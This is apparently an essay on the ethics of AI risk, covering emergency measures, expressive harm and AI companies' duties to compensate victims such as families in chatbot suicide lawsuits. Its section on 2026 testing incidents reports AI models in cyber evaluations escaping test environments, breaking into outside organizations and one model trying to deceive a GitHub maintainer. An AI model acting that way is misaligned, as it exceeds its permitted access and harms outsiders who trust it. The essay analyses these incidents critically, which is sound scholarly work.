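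It is hard to believe partly because the climber who breaks a bone at four feet is the same person who avoids a deadly fall. With AI, an early failure may kill some people for the sake of others, and Cappelen and colleagues define a failure as an event that causes at least 10,000 deaths. A safety net would be better for the climber than either giving or refusing the chalk. Cappelen and colleagues think that limiting the damage from AI in this way faces serious difficulties, but necessity requires us to look for a way to do it before we accept an early failure.

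Sterri and Skjelbred propose using unemployment instead. If AI replaced workers quickly enough, labor movements might unite across borders and force governments to ban advanced AI research. In the short run, their plan could mean speeding up automation and opposing policies that soften its effects, such as labor protections or a universal basic income. They admit the plan is "ethically dubious" and could bring authoritarian governments to power or make war more likely. But they think it is better than allowing accidents, because firms are normally permitted to replace workers with machines.

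That comparison seems too generous. They explain that automation is normally permissible largely because it benefits almost everyone in the long run, but their strategy aims to halt the research that would produce many of those benefits. Opposing a basic income so that unemployed workers will be angry enough to protest also uses their hardship as a means, even if replacing them with machines did not. The plan might have to be secret too, since workers would be unlikely to trust allies who had helped put them out of work.

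### The 2026 testing incidents

Safety tests can also put outsiders at risk. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then searched its own records and reported on July 30 that its models had broken into three real organizations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that models it was testing had targeted real people (*Incident Report*, 2026).

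| | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Test runs reviewed | 141,006 | 122 |
| Runs that affected or targeted outsiders | 6 | 10 |
| Internet access | Left open by mistake | Allowed on purpose |
| Who was affected | Three organizations; one lost login details and several hundred database records | Users of the software site GitHub, including a maintainer whom a model tried to deceive |
| How the tester found out | A search of old records | A security alert during the test |
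| Who heard directly | The organizations it could reach | GitHub, its affected users and other parties |
| What changed | More monitoring of tests and stricter checks on outside contractors | Tighter limits on internet access, and monitoring that can block actions during a test |

Two of the three organizations in Anthropic's report had not noticed the intrusions, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it published the report. In September it disclosed a fourth case that its first search had missed. By then it had widened the search to 481 million records and found no more cases, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Anthropic has agreed to an independent investigation, initially lasting eight weeks, by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. AISI found no evidence of lasting damage or other real-world harm from its tests, and it also plans a review by METR.

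The outsiders had done nothing to become liable to harm, so only a lesser-evil justification could apply. The tests may well have been proportionate, because developers need to know before releasing a model whether it can carry out cyberattacks, and the known harm was small compared with what a widely available hacking tool could do. Neither organization intended to use the outsiders as a means, although one of the models tried to deceive them to complete its task.

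The tests are much harder to justify as necessary. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, so leaving the connection open served no purpose. It says that checking the connections beforehand and monitoring the tests could have revealed the problem sooner. AISI wanted its agents to be able to download tools and work under the same conditions as a skilled human attacker. But it already had finer controls on internet access in all its other evaluations, and it now plans to use such controls in its cyber tests while keeping the tests realistic.

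AISI could reply that necessity depends on what people know at the time. A victim who has no reason to suspect a hidden trapdoor does nothing wrong by fighting an attacker. Earlier models had not behaved like this, and AISI had judged the risk acceptable. But it admits it was too slow to review that judgment as models improved. Its own incident began on July 25, four days after OpenAI's disclosure and two days after Anthropic stopped its cyber tests.

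The incidents also show that a warning does not always require deaths. AISI had never seen models show autonomy and deception so clearly in the real world without specific prompting, and its report gave other testers a chance to learn from it. Someone who favors using accidents to win a ban could object that the incidents led to better testing, not a ban. That is true, but it is weak evidence that governments will act only after people die.

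### Violence against AI companies

Violence against an AI researcher does not count as self-defense under the tests, even if the danger from AI is real. Someone who thinks AI will probably kill everyone might conclude otherwise by comparing her to the jealous attacker.

The comparison fails partly because a researcher does not aim to kill anyone, and whether her work ever kills anyone depends on many other people's decisions. Some philosophers also deny that people who contribute very little to a threat are liable to serious harm, though this is disputed. If 110 people each pour a liter of water into a bath in which someone is drowning a victim, it seems permissible for the victim to kill one of them if that is the only way to escape. But the case depends on that last condition, and killing a researcher would not prevent an AI catastrophe, because her colleagues and her company's rivals would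 continue the work.

Violence is also unnecessary because people who fear AI can vote, strike, sue, protest and campaign for regulation. It might well set back the regulation they want by making everyone who worries about AI look dangerous. An attack on a building would also endanger cleaners, guards and firefighters, who are not liable to be harmed.

A violent activist might answer that resistance can be justified even when it is hopeless. Many people think that a man surrounded by killers may shoot one of them even if he will die anyway, perhaps because he is defending his honor or protesting the wrong. But the killers are about to murder him and he has no other way to resist, whereas an activist can protest without hurting anyone.

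An activist who attacks an AI company because of her own forecast could also be mistaken about the company. Suppose a homeowner mistakes a harmless visitor for the visitor's twin brother, an escaped murderer, and aims a gun at him. Her mistake is reasonable, but many philosophers still think that others may now use force to stop her. The activist risks making the same kind of mistake, with much weaker evidence.

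### When the stakes are very high

Defenders of exceptional measures can accept these tests and argue that extinction is bad enough for the measures to pass. The lesser-evil justification gets stronger as the harm prevented gets larger, and OHCHR accepts that a state may sometimes conduct "quite intrusive surveillance" when the specific risk justifies it. On this view, rules that suit burglary and terrorism are too strict for a danger that could kill everyone.

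High stakes are a good argument that a harmful measure is proportionate, but a weaker argument that it is necessary, because they also make milder measures more valuable. Defenders of the harmful measure have to show that it would reduce the risk more than milder measures would, and they cannot show this from the stakes alone if nobody knows whether it would work.

Suppose a harmful emergency measure has a 10 percent chance of cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point, and otherwise causes a backlash that raises the risk by 0.2 points. Its expected effect on the risk is

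0.1 × (−1) + 0.9 × 0.2 = +0.08 points

which amounts to 6.4 million extra expected deaths. If the chance of success is 20 percent instead, the measure lowers the risk by 0.04 points and saves 3.2 million expected lives. Whether it saves or costs millions of lives therefore depends on an estimate that could easily be wrong by ten percentage points. An inspection program that reliably cut the risk by 0.05 points would be better in both cases. Someone who wanted to use both measures would still have to show that the harmful one adds anything.

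People who maximize expected value can agree with all of this. They disagree with defenders of rights when their best guess slightly favors the harmful measure. If they estimate that it would lower the risk of catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points, saving 800,000 lives in expectation, they would support the measure. Defenders of rights reply that a guess is not enough to justify harming innocent people, and that anyone who wants to do so has to show that it will help.

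Such evidence has to be about the measure, so we can gather it for some measures even though the catastrophe has never happened. Some measures are easier to test than others. A government can find out whether its inspectors would notice a secret training run by asking a company to hide one, but it has no comparable way to find out whether a thousand deaths would lead to a lasting ban.

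## Dignity and what ranking victims expresses

A donor who funds AI security research instead of a legal clinic violates nobody's rights, but a man who stays in jail because the clinic has no money may object to the donor's reasons as well as to the result. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson and the legal scholar Richard Pildes set out a theory of such objections in *Expressive Theories of Law* (2000). On their view, the attitude an act expresses depends on the person's reason for doing it. A daughter who stays away from the hospital to avoid infecting her mother shows concern for her, but if she stays away because she finds hospitals unpleasant, she shows a lack of concern, even though the mother gets no visit in either case.

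Anderson and Pildes say that a person suffers an expressive harm when others treat her according to principles that express a negative or inappropriate attitude toward her. If neighbors carelessly toss beer bottles onto her lawn, she has to clean up the mess, just as she would if the wind had blown them there, but she also suffers from their disregard for her. In *Expressive Theories of Law* (2000), Adler had questioned whether a state can have attitudes at all. Anderson and Pildes reply that what a law expresses depends on its public meaning. If lawmakers denied black people the vote merely to please white voters, their law would express contempt even if none of them felt any.

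Anderson and Pildes also deny that expressive harms can go on the same scale as other harms, so an expected-value calculation cannot simply add the insult to the others. Posner and Sunstein (2017), in *Moral Commitments in Cost-Benefit Analysis*, think that agencies should count moral values because people lose welfare when a policy compromises values they care about. Doing so would improve many calculations, but it measures how much people mind, and people used to contempt may mind it less than they should.

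Putting a price on lives raises a similar dispute. Anderson argues in *Cost-Benefit Analysis, Safety, and Environmental Quality* that human life and the environment should not be regarded as mere commodities. Her argument counts against anyone who thinks the $7 million in Shulman and Thornley's calculation captures everything that matters about a death, but less against an official who uses the figure only to compare vaccines with road barriers. Using the same figure for rich and poor could even express equal respect for them.

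Jonker (2026), in *A Dilemma for Expressive Arguments Against Markets*, doubts that anyone can establish this kind of objection by reflection alone. Suppose a critic says that a market in some good expresses contempt for human life. If she means that the market is evidence of contempt, she needs research to show it, and her real objection is to the contempt. If she means that the market stands for contempt by convention, people could change the convention and keep the market. Likewise, a large budget for preventing AI catastrophes does not by itself show that officials despise the poor, and if the public sees it that way, officials may be able to change its meaning by explaining it better. An expressive objection therefore has to point to the officials' reasons or the social context, not only to the size of the budget.

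### Replaceable, negligible or unheard

Someone whose case a regulator puts last might complain that the regulator treats her as replaceable. Arthur would invite this complaint if he let his ten patients die, expecting to save fifty other people, and thought the fifty fully made up for the ten. But he can add up lives without thinking this. As Chappell's defense of aggregation implies, each of the ten deaths is a separate loss, and Arthur can regret all of them while believing he was right to prevent more deaths.

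A victim may also object that the regulator calls her injury negligible. In *AI and the falling sky*, Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) imagine effective altruists, who aim to do as much good as they can, replying that present AI harms are insignificant from the perspective of humankind as a whole. That reply confuses the size of an injury with its share of the world's suffering. A wrongful arrest barely changes the total, but it may be the worst thing that ever happens to the man arrested. Some defenders of partial aggregation base it on respect, but it is open to the same objection, because it lets a regulator tell ten million overcharged customers that their losses do not count at all against one death.

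She might also complain that she had no say. Jecker and colleagues cite a 2019 review of 84 documents on AI ethics, which found that African and South American countries were not represented. Saeri and colleagues got their probabilities of catastrophe from 272 experts. That is reasonable, since experts may well know more than victims about how likely a disaster is. But they can't work out from that expertise how many wrongful arrests a society should accept in exchange for a lower risk.

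A regulator can answer one of these complaints without answering the others. For example, it could consult every victim and still call their injuries trivial.

### The hijacked aircraft

All three complaints appear in a German case about whether the armed forces could shoot down a hijacked plane to stop hijackers from crashing it into people on the ground. In its *Judgment of 15 February 2006*, the Federal Constitutional Court struck down the law that allowed this. It held that the state would be treating innocent passengers and crew as "mere objects" by killing them as a means of saving others.

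Defenders of the law had argued that the passengers were doomed anyway, which amounts to calling the rest of their lives negligible. The court replied that the constitution protects a life equally however little of it remains. It added that officials on the ground would seldom know for certain that the passengers were doomed, because they would have to act within minutes on poor information. Others had suggested that people accept the risk of being shot down when they board a plane, which the court called "an entirely preposterous fiction". The court held that shooting down a plane with only attackers on board would not violate their dignity, since they are responsible for the danger and can end it by giving up their plan. But it declared the whole provision void, even for such planes, because the federal legislature had no authority to pass it, according to the court's press release, *Authorisation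 to shoot down aircraft in the Aviation Security Act void* (2006).

The ruling restricts whom the state may kill but gives much less guidance on whom it must help first. The Federal Constitutional Court accepted that the state also has a duty to protect people on the ground, but gave it wide discretion over which constitutional means to use. A German government that moved money from discrimination cases to AI security would normally be acting within that discretion, but might exceed it if the move left some people's lives without any effective protection.

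The court did not decide whether citizens have a duty, as some had argued, to give up their lives when this is the only way to save the community and its legal order from destruction. It left the question open because hijackers do not threaten the survival of the state. An AI catastrophe could, so even this strict ruling does not settle what a government may do to prevent one.

### Software that reduces injuries

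A German government commission had to decide whether self-driving cars may be programmed to save the greater number. Its report, *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), accepts the Federal Constitutional Court's 2006 ruling. It prohibits offsetting victims against one another and choosing between them by age, sex or physical condition, but it says that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable.

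The commission reasons that when engineers write the software, nobody knows who the victims will be. If the program lowers the risk to every road user equally, it was in the interests even of those it later fails to save. The commission compares this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people but lowers everyone's risk before anyone knows who will be harmed. Christoph Lütge, a member of the commission, draws the same contrast in *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, an interview published by the Technical University of Munich. He says the hijacked plane contains real, identifiable people, whereas the software is general and classifies nobody in advance.

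Requiring an equal reduction in everyone's risk can lead to more deaths. Suppose ten million road users each have a 4-in-100,000 chance of dying in a crash this year. One program lowers everyone's risk to 3 in 100,000. Another lowers it to 2 in 100,000 for the eight million motorists but raises it to 6 in 100,000 for the two million cyclists.

| | Motorists' lives saved | Cyclists' lives saved | Total |
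|---|---|---|---|
| Same reduction for everyone | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Motorists protected at cyclists' expense | 160 | −40 | 120 |

The second program saves 20 more people, but a cyclist could fairly complain that its designers treated her as replaceable. The program also seems to break the commission's rule that people who create traffic risks must not sacrifice those who don't.

It is less clear that the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving can approve the first program and still condemn the law on hijacked planes. Before anyone boards, that law may also reduce everyone's risk, since anybody might be on the ground when a plane comes down, and the passengers would probably die anyway. If benefiting everyone in advance were enough, the court should have found that the law did not violate the passengers' dignity. The difference must lie in the officer's later order to kill particular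 people, but a car that swerves into one pedestrian to avoid five also kills a particular person. The commission seems to have noticed the difficulty. It calls every killing by an automated vehicle wrong, and says that its members could not agree on what a car should do when several people are already in danger and the only aim is to save as many as possible.

An AI safety budget is easier to defend than the car or the plane because an official who funds one program rather than another usually kills nobody. Like the software, the budget can also be adopted before anyone knows who will be hurt. Work to prevent extinction meets the commission's condition unusually well because it lowers the same risk for everyone alive.

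Moving resources to AI security may not be in everyone's interest, even judged before anyone knows who will be harmed. Suppose a regulator moves inspectors from face-recognition software to AI security. Everyone's chance of dying this year falls by one in a million, but for members of one minority the chance of a wrongful arrest rises from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. For them the move is a good bet only if a wrongful arrest is less than a hundredth as bad as death (0.0001 × 1/100 = 0.000001). Many people would say that a night in a cell is less bad than that and a year in prison is worse. Even if the bet is good, the minority gains less from it than everyone else. And if a man is already in jail, it doesn't help him that the move was in his interest before anyone knew who would be arrested.

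### Does talk of extinction divert attention?

Jecker and colleagues argue that existential risk makes headlines so easily that it diverts attention from immediate threats, including biased algorithms, misinformation and the loss of privacy. They are especially suspicious when the warnings come from technology executives, who have a financial interest in AI. They still want policymakers to take existential risk seriously, alongside other urgent problems.

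Some researchers who write about the global South make the charge more sharply. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* repeats one author's earlier accusation that wealthy parties in the North are "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering". However, the article says that the usual focus on immediate harms does not adequately describe the harm AI may do in the South. Campaigners in rich countries who list present harms can therefore leave people out too.

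Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim about diversion in three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, included 3,000 Americans; the second, in May, included 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons; and the third, in June, included 4,800 Americans. Participants read five headlines with short lead texts about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group read none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, or how large their impact would be.

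Headlines about extinction made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The rating of its capability to cause immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and by a statistically uncertain 0.12 in the third. The best evidence that the headlines divert concern from immediate harms came from the second experiment, in which they lowered the perceived impact of those harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. That result fell just short of significance after adjustment (p = 0.051), and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. In the third experiment, people rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they had read.

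A few alarming headlines probably do not make the public care less about present victims. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) conclude that campaigns about extinction have failed to mobilize people for long, and that concern about AI grows more when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. But money could still be diverted from present victims, because a donor cannot spend the same dollar on both extinction and present harms, even if people can worry more about both at once. Jecker and colleagues point out that MacAskill, a leading longtermist, concedes that longtermism favors moving resources away from present problems such as global poverty.

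### Ranking people with respect

A regulator that refuses to compare AI harms still has a fixed number of inspectors, so some victims will have to wait. If ranking were an insult in itself, a hospital would insult every patient who waits while its doctors treat a heart attack. Anderson and Pildes's theory doesn't imply this, because they ask whether a person with the right attitudes would accept the reason for an act. A doctor who respected all her patients would accept the heart attack as a reason to make the others wait.

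Refusing to count people can itself be insulting. If a regulator tossed a coin to decide whether to prevent one suicide or fifty, the families of the fifty could ask whether the other forty-nine deaths made any difference to her. Toby Ord makes a similar complaint on behalf of future generations. In a passage that Jecker and colleagues quote, he writes that neglecting them "privileges a tiny minority of humans". Jecker and colleagues reply that people who never exist because AI has wiped out humanity are not wronged. Even if that is right, it does not apply to the billions of people alive now, whom extinction would kill.

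Critics of existential-risk research can be dismissive too. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Nature* editorial that calls for discussion of "actual risks" instead of "fearmongering narratives". A parent who sincerely fears that AI will kill her children may hear the same contempt in this that present victims complain about. The editors may be right that her fear is exaggerated, but they could say so without implying that she is trying to scare people.

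If officials must rank, they can still do it respectfully. The commission on automated driving wanted the rules for programming cars to be public, as transparent as possible and reviewed by an independent body. An agency that funds AI safety could publish the weights it gives to different harms and let people who have suffered them argue for other weights, without giving them a veto. It could also admit which injuries it is leaving unaddressed. Anderson and Pildes think such acknowledgment matters to people. They cite evidence that landowners accept land reform more readily if they receive even token compensation, and they argue that this is because the payment recognizes their loss.

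On Anderson and Pildes's account, the attitude an agency expresses lies in the reasons on which its officials act, so respecting dignity takes more than a kinder press release about the same budget. Those reasons show up in the agency's other decisions. Suppose an agency spends $99 million of its $100 million on catastrophic risk and says that it neglects wrongful arrests only because it has no money left. If it then refuses to pay for a $20,000 audit that would prevent one such arrest, but spends more than that on a reception, the man who is arrested has good evidence that the agency never treated his injury as a reason to act.

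## What AI developers owe to people they have already harmed

A man jailed because of a faulty face-recognition match can ask any public agency to take his injury seriously, but corrective justice explains why he can ask more of the police force that jailed him. Detroit paid Robert Williams $300,000 after its police jailed him because of such a match. No other city owed him compensation, however much money it had.

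Aristotle distinguished corrective justice from distributive justice in Book V of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. Distributive justice concerns how a community shares out goods such as wealth and honor according to merit. In corrective justice, a judge considers only what one person did to another, so it makes no difference whether a good man robbed a bad one or the reverse. If each starts with 10 and one takes 4 from the other, they end up with 14 and 6, and the judge moves 4 back. Aristotle admitted that "gain" is an odd word for what someone gets by wounding another person, and it is even odder when applied to a company whose user has died.

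The legal philosopher Ernest Weinrib argues in *The Idea of Private Law* (1995) that the wrongdoer's gain and the victim's loss need not be material. The wrongdoer has breached a duty that corresponds to the victim's right. Because the same wrong connects them, a court needs reasons that apply to both. This rules out the defendant's wealth, the victim's poverty and the need to deter other companies. Jules Coleman once thought corrective justice was satisfied as long as somebody made good a wrongful loss, but in *Risks and Wrongs* (1992) he placed the duty on whoever is responsible for the loss.

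John Gardner, in *What Is Tort Law For?* (2011), explains why a wrongdoer still has a duty after causing harm. A father promises to take his children to the beach today, but an emergency keeps him away. His reasons for taking them remain, so he should do the next best thing and take them tomorrow. Gardner thinks repair continues the original duty in the same way. A chatbot company that carelessly harms a user can no longer avoid harming her, but it can pay for her treatment and tell her what went wrong.

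A duty of repair is owed by a particular agent to a particular victim because of a past wrong. A general duty to reduce future harm, by contrast, applies to anyone who can help, whoever caused the danger, and it usually leaves them free to choose whom to help.

### Why a debt comes before a gift

Suppose again that Arthur's own company wrongfully caused his ten patients' illness. The argument that he must treat them, even though the research would save 50 lives in expectation, runs as follows:

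1. Someone who has wrongfully injured another person owes that person repair.
2. Nobody may spend what she owes one person on other people just because it would do them more good.
3. So a wrongdoer must set aside the cost of repair before choosing among other projects by expected value.

Ordinary debts support the second premise. If Dana has borrowed $5,000 from a neighbor, she can't settle the debt by giving the money to a malaria charity. The charity may well do more good with it than he would, but he is entitled to decide how to use it. Bankruptcy law also puts debts before gifts, since courts can generally recover money that an insolvent company gave away instead of paying its creditors.

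If Arthur pays his debt, 40 more people die in expectation. Someone who maximizes expected value will object to this, and defenders of corrective justice have to accept the loss. But an exception for better uses of the money would cancel nearly every debt, because some safety project will almost always save more lives than compensating one victim. A company that had this excuse today would have it again next year. Even someone who cares only about results has a reason to reject the exception, because companies that expect to pay for injuries take more care to avoid them.

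The analogy is imperfect because a lender chooses to lend and knows how much he is owed, whereas the victim of an accident agreed to nothing. That seems to make her claim stronger. A company that has caused a death cannot fully repair the harm, since money cannot bring back the dead, but it still owes the family the next best thing.

Large companies rarely have to choose between repair and safety research. In 2024, Google made a $2.7 billion deal with the chatbot company Character.AI to rehire its founders and license its technology. The two companies have since agreed to settle five lawsuits over harm to young people, on undisclosed terms. If each family had received $10 million, the total would be less than 2 percent of that deal's price.

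### Delay, insurance and who has to pay

Gardner's account allows a wrongdoer to delay repair for a good enough reason. If paying a claim this month would force a company to switch off the only system holding back an attack on hospitals, the company should pay next month, with interest. But interest does not make up for every delay, because a person who needs psychiatric treatment now may benefit less from it in three years.

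An emergency can also outweigh a duty without canceling it. The philosopher Joel Feinberg imagined a hiker caught in a blizzard who breaks into a locked cabin and burns the owner's furniture to keep warm. Almost everyone thinks the hiker may do this but should pay for the furniture afterward. Likewise, a developer that had to injure someone to prevent a catastrophe would still owe that person compensation.

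Paying through an insurer is compatible with corrective justice, since the victim gets what the company owes her and the company has paid for the insurance. But an insurer cannot apologize on the company's behalf or explain decisions that only the company's staff understand.

Donors who had no part in the injury have no duty of repair, though they may have other duties if they profited from it. A campaigner who thinks philanthropists should put present victims first therefore needs a different argument. A government has to repair the wrongs of its own police and tax officials, but not those of private companies. It does have to provide courts where victims can claim compensation from those companies, or an equivalent system. New Zealand has compensated accident victims through a public scheme since 1974 and mostly bars them from suing. Coleman thought a comprehensive scheme of this kind could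 replace the wrongdoer's duty. A levy on AI developers could fund a similar scheme.

### How often AI companies compensate anyone

Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *What Comes After Harm?*, studied the aftermath of 1,060 incidents in AIAAIC, a public database of AI controversies. They drew up a list of ten kinds of response from 200 incidents that had led to concrete action, then used a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, to look for each kind in all 1,060.

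| Goal | Response | Share of incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgment (54%) | Statement by those responsible | 51% |
| | Public outcry | 9% |
| Attribution (47%) | Investigation | 34% |
| | Legal action | 17% |
| Remedy (15%) | Fine, prosecution or other penalty | 11% |
| | Compensation | 6% |
| Reform (28%) | Removal of content or product recall | 11% |
| | Change in design | 11% |
| | Change in law or policy | 7% |
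| | Permanent withdrawal of a product or feature | 4% |

The figure for acknowledgment is less encouraging than it looks, because it includes company statements that deny everything. Tesla, for example, answered a lawsuit over a crash by publishing vehicle logs that suggested the driver was at fault. Penalties do not count as repair in Aristotle's sense either, since fines normally go to the state. Compensation is the only response that pays victims directly, and it occurred in 65 incidents, in widely varying amounts. A court in Milan ordered Google to pay an entrepreneur €3,800 for the damage its autocomplete suggestions did to his reputation, while two background-check companies paid $10.5 million to people whose records they had got wrong.

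The 6 percent figure is only a rough guide. When Xiao and colleagues checked the model against human coders, it classified responses correctly about 87 percent of the time. Errors matter most for rare responses. If the model wrongly found compensation in 3 percent of the incidents that had none, about half of the 65 would be mistakes. On the other hand, the database relies mainly on public sources and so misses private settlements. Some of the incidents may also have wronged nobody, or left no loss that money could repair. The study therefore cannot establish what share of the people with a valid claim ever receive anything, but it does show that companies issue statements far more often than they are known to pay.

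### The lawsuits over chatbot deaths

Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, killed himself following long conversations with a chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character. In January 2026 she agreed to settle with the company, its founders and Google. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the federal court in Florida then dismissed the case, giving the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen it. The defendants also settled four cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, according to ABC17 News.

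*Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the companies did not disclose the terms and that the court filings contain no admission of liability. The five families may well have preferred a certain payment to years in court. But if repair includes an honest account of what happened, a settlement with secret terms and no admission is only partial repair. Character.AI had already announced in October 2025 that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended chats with its characters, which may protect other children but does nothing for these families.

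The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI in August 2025, claiming that ChatGPT acted as a "suicide coach". The case is still open. In February 2026, *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) joined it with other suits against OpenAI in San Francisco, though the Raines opposed this. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists five wrongful-death claims among them, concerning people aged 16 to 48.

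The litigation has grown since then. *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) counted about two dozen suits in July, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman appointed lead lawyers for the plaintiffs (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). More families sued in October, including that of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (December 1, 2026) described the families as still finding out whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

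Another case, in federal court, concerns a man who killed his mother and then himself, allegedly under ChatGPT's influence. In April 2026 a judge refused to dismiss or pause it, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

State governments are also suing OpenAI. Florida sued in June 2026, and eight more states followed on October 14. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the eight states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety, especially to parents. These suits could change how OpenAI behaves, but a penalty paid to Nebraska would not repair what happened to the Raines.

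### Did the chatbot cause the death?

A company has to repair only losses that it caused, and OpenAI denies causing Adam Raine's death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports OpenAI's defense that Adam told ChatGPT he had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used it, and that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times. OpenAI has also publicly expressed sympathy to the family, while arguing that the complaint quoted his chats selectively.

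According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, the family's complaint alleges that OpenAI could detect and stop dangerous conversations, and that it used this technology to block requests for copyrighted material but not conversations about self-harm. If OpenAI had a duty to end such conversations, the court should ask whether Adam would have lived if ChatGPT had ended them. His earlier suicidal thoughts are relevant but not decisive. A careless driver who hits a frail pedestrian has to pay for the injuries even if a stronger person would have walked away.

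Mathias Habib's family would be in a different position if its lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) are right that he had no history of mental health problems and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause for his death.

Causation is even harder to prove from statistics. The chatbot in the earlier example drives about ten of its million users to suicide. Suppose another 90 would have killed themselves in the same period anyway, and nothing distinguishes the cases. The chance that the chatbot caused any given one of the 100 deaths is then only 10 percent. American civil courts generally require proof that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm, so all 100 families would lose and the company would pay nothing for the ten deaths it caused. If the chatbot had instead caused 110 deaths, the chance would be 55 percent for each of the 200, and the company would have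 to pay every family, including those of the 90 people whose deaths it did not cause.

A court could instead award each of the 100 families a tenth of the full damages. The company would then pay the right total, which is all that deterrence requires. But the ten families it had wronged would get only a tenth of what it owed them, and most of the money would go to people it had not harmed. This problem is less severe for chatbots than for pollution or drugs, because chat records show what the chatbot told each person. Both sides in the Raine case rely on the chat records.

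### Several companies and a gunman

Many AI products have more than one maker. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes supply chains in which different firms provide the computing power, the data, the model and the app. Each firm can then blame the others. According to the families' lawyers, Character.AI's founders developed the underlying technology while working at Google and left after Google refused to release their chatbot. The lawyers argued that Google was therefore partly responsible. Google could have replied that it had acted more carefully by refusing to release the chatbot.

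One solution is to let a victim collect the full amount from any firm that contributed enough to the harm, and leave the firms to divide the cost among themselves. This is fairer than making the victim work out each firm's share, since the firms know much more about who did what. It can be unfair to a firm that played a small part if the main wrongdoer is bankrupt. But someone has to bear that loss, and there seems to be little reason to leave it with the victim, who is the only party who did nothing wrong.

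Responsibility is harder to assign when a user decides to hurt someone else. In February 2026, a shooter attacked a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Michigan Public (2026) reports that seven lawsuits accuse OpenAI of negligence for not alerting the authorities after it flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning". In a suit over the 2025 Florida State University shooting, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

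On Gardner's view, OpenAI owes repair only if it had a duty to warn, however terrible the loss, because repair continues an earlier duty. If it had that duty, the gunman's guilt does not excuse it, just as a lifeguard who ignores an attempted drowning can't excuse herself by pointing to the attacker. The Tumbler Ridge families seem to have the stronger argument for such a duty, because they allege that OpenAI had already noticed the danger.

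### Useful products that injure without fault

A developer might take every reasonable precaution and still injure people. American law sometimes makes manufacturers pay for injuries from defective products without proof of carelessness, but *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) says it is unclear whether this rule covers language models. Corrective justice may not apply if nobody did wrong, but the injured person could still have a claim if paying for injuries is a condition of being allowed to run the risk.

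Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, examines that possibility with the example of Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies. Ten million people like him live under flight paths, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of being badly hurt by falling debris, so about ten of them can expect to be. A piece of debris hits Jeb and he loses an arm. The airlines could have adopted either of two policies:

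| | Paid to everyone at risk | Paid to each injured person | Expected payment per person | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation for the risk | $0.50 | nothing more | $0.50 | $5 million |
| Compensation for the injury | nothing | $500,000 | $0.50 | $5 million |

Most people would find it outrageous to tell Jeb that he has already had his 50 cents, but a contractualist who judges principles ex ante can't explain why. Both policies are worth the same to Jeb beforehand, and if the airlines raised the first payment to a dollar, a risk-neutral person would prefer that policy. Endörfer calls this the callousness objection.

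An ex ante contractualist could reply that everyone has a duty to help an injured man like Jeb, whatever the airlines have paid him. Endörfer answers that if this duty covers only a ride to the hospital, it leaves Jeb much worse off than he needs to be, and if it is generous enough to make up for his injury, the ex post view can allow flying too. The ex ante view would then lose its main advantage, that it forbids fewer useful activities.

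Another reply is that real people are risk-averse and would rather have $500,000 after losing an arm than a dollar now. Endörfer thinks a larger payment in advance, such as $10,000, would change their minds. Paying that to ten million people would cost $100 billion instead of $5 million. If 100 million passengers shared the bill, each would pay $1,000 rather than five cents, so each would have good reason to object. But a few dollars per person might be enough to offset such a small risk, and that would cost each passenger well under a dollar. The callousness objection therefore still holds, although his example makes it look weaker than it is.

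Endörfer prefers to judge ex post. Somebody will almost certainly lose an arm, and that person could reject a principle that permitted flying without compensation. Full compensation, as Nozick defines it, leaves the victim no worse off than if the act had never happened. If she receives it, the people who would otherwise have to give up flying have a stronger complaint than she does, so the flights may go ahead.

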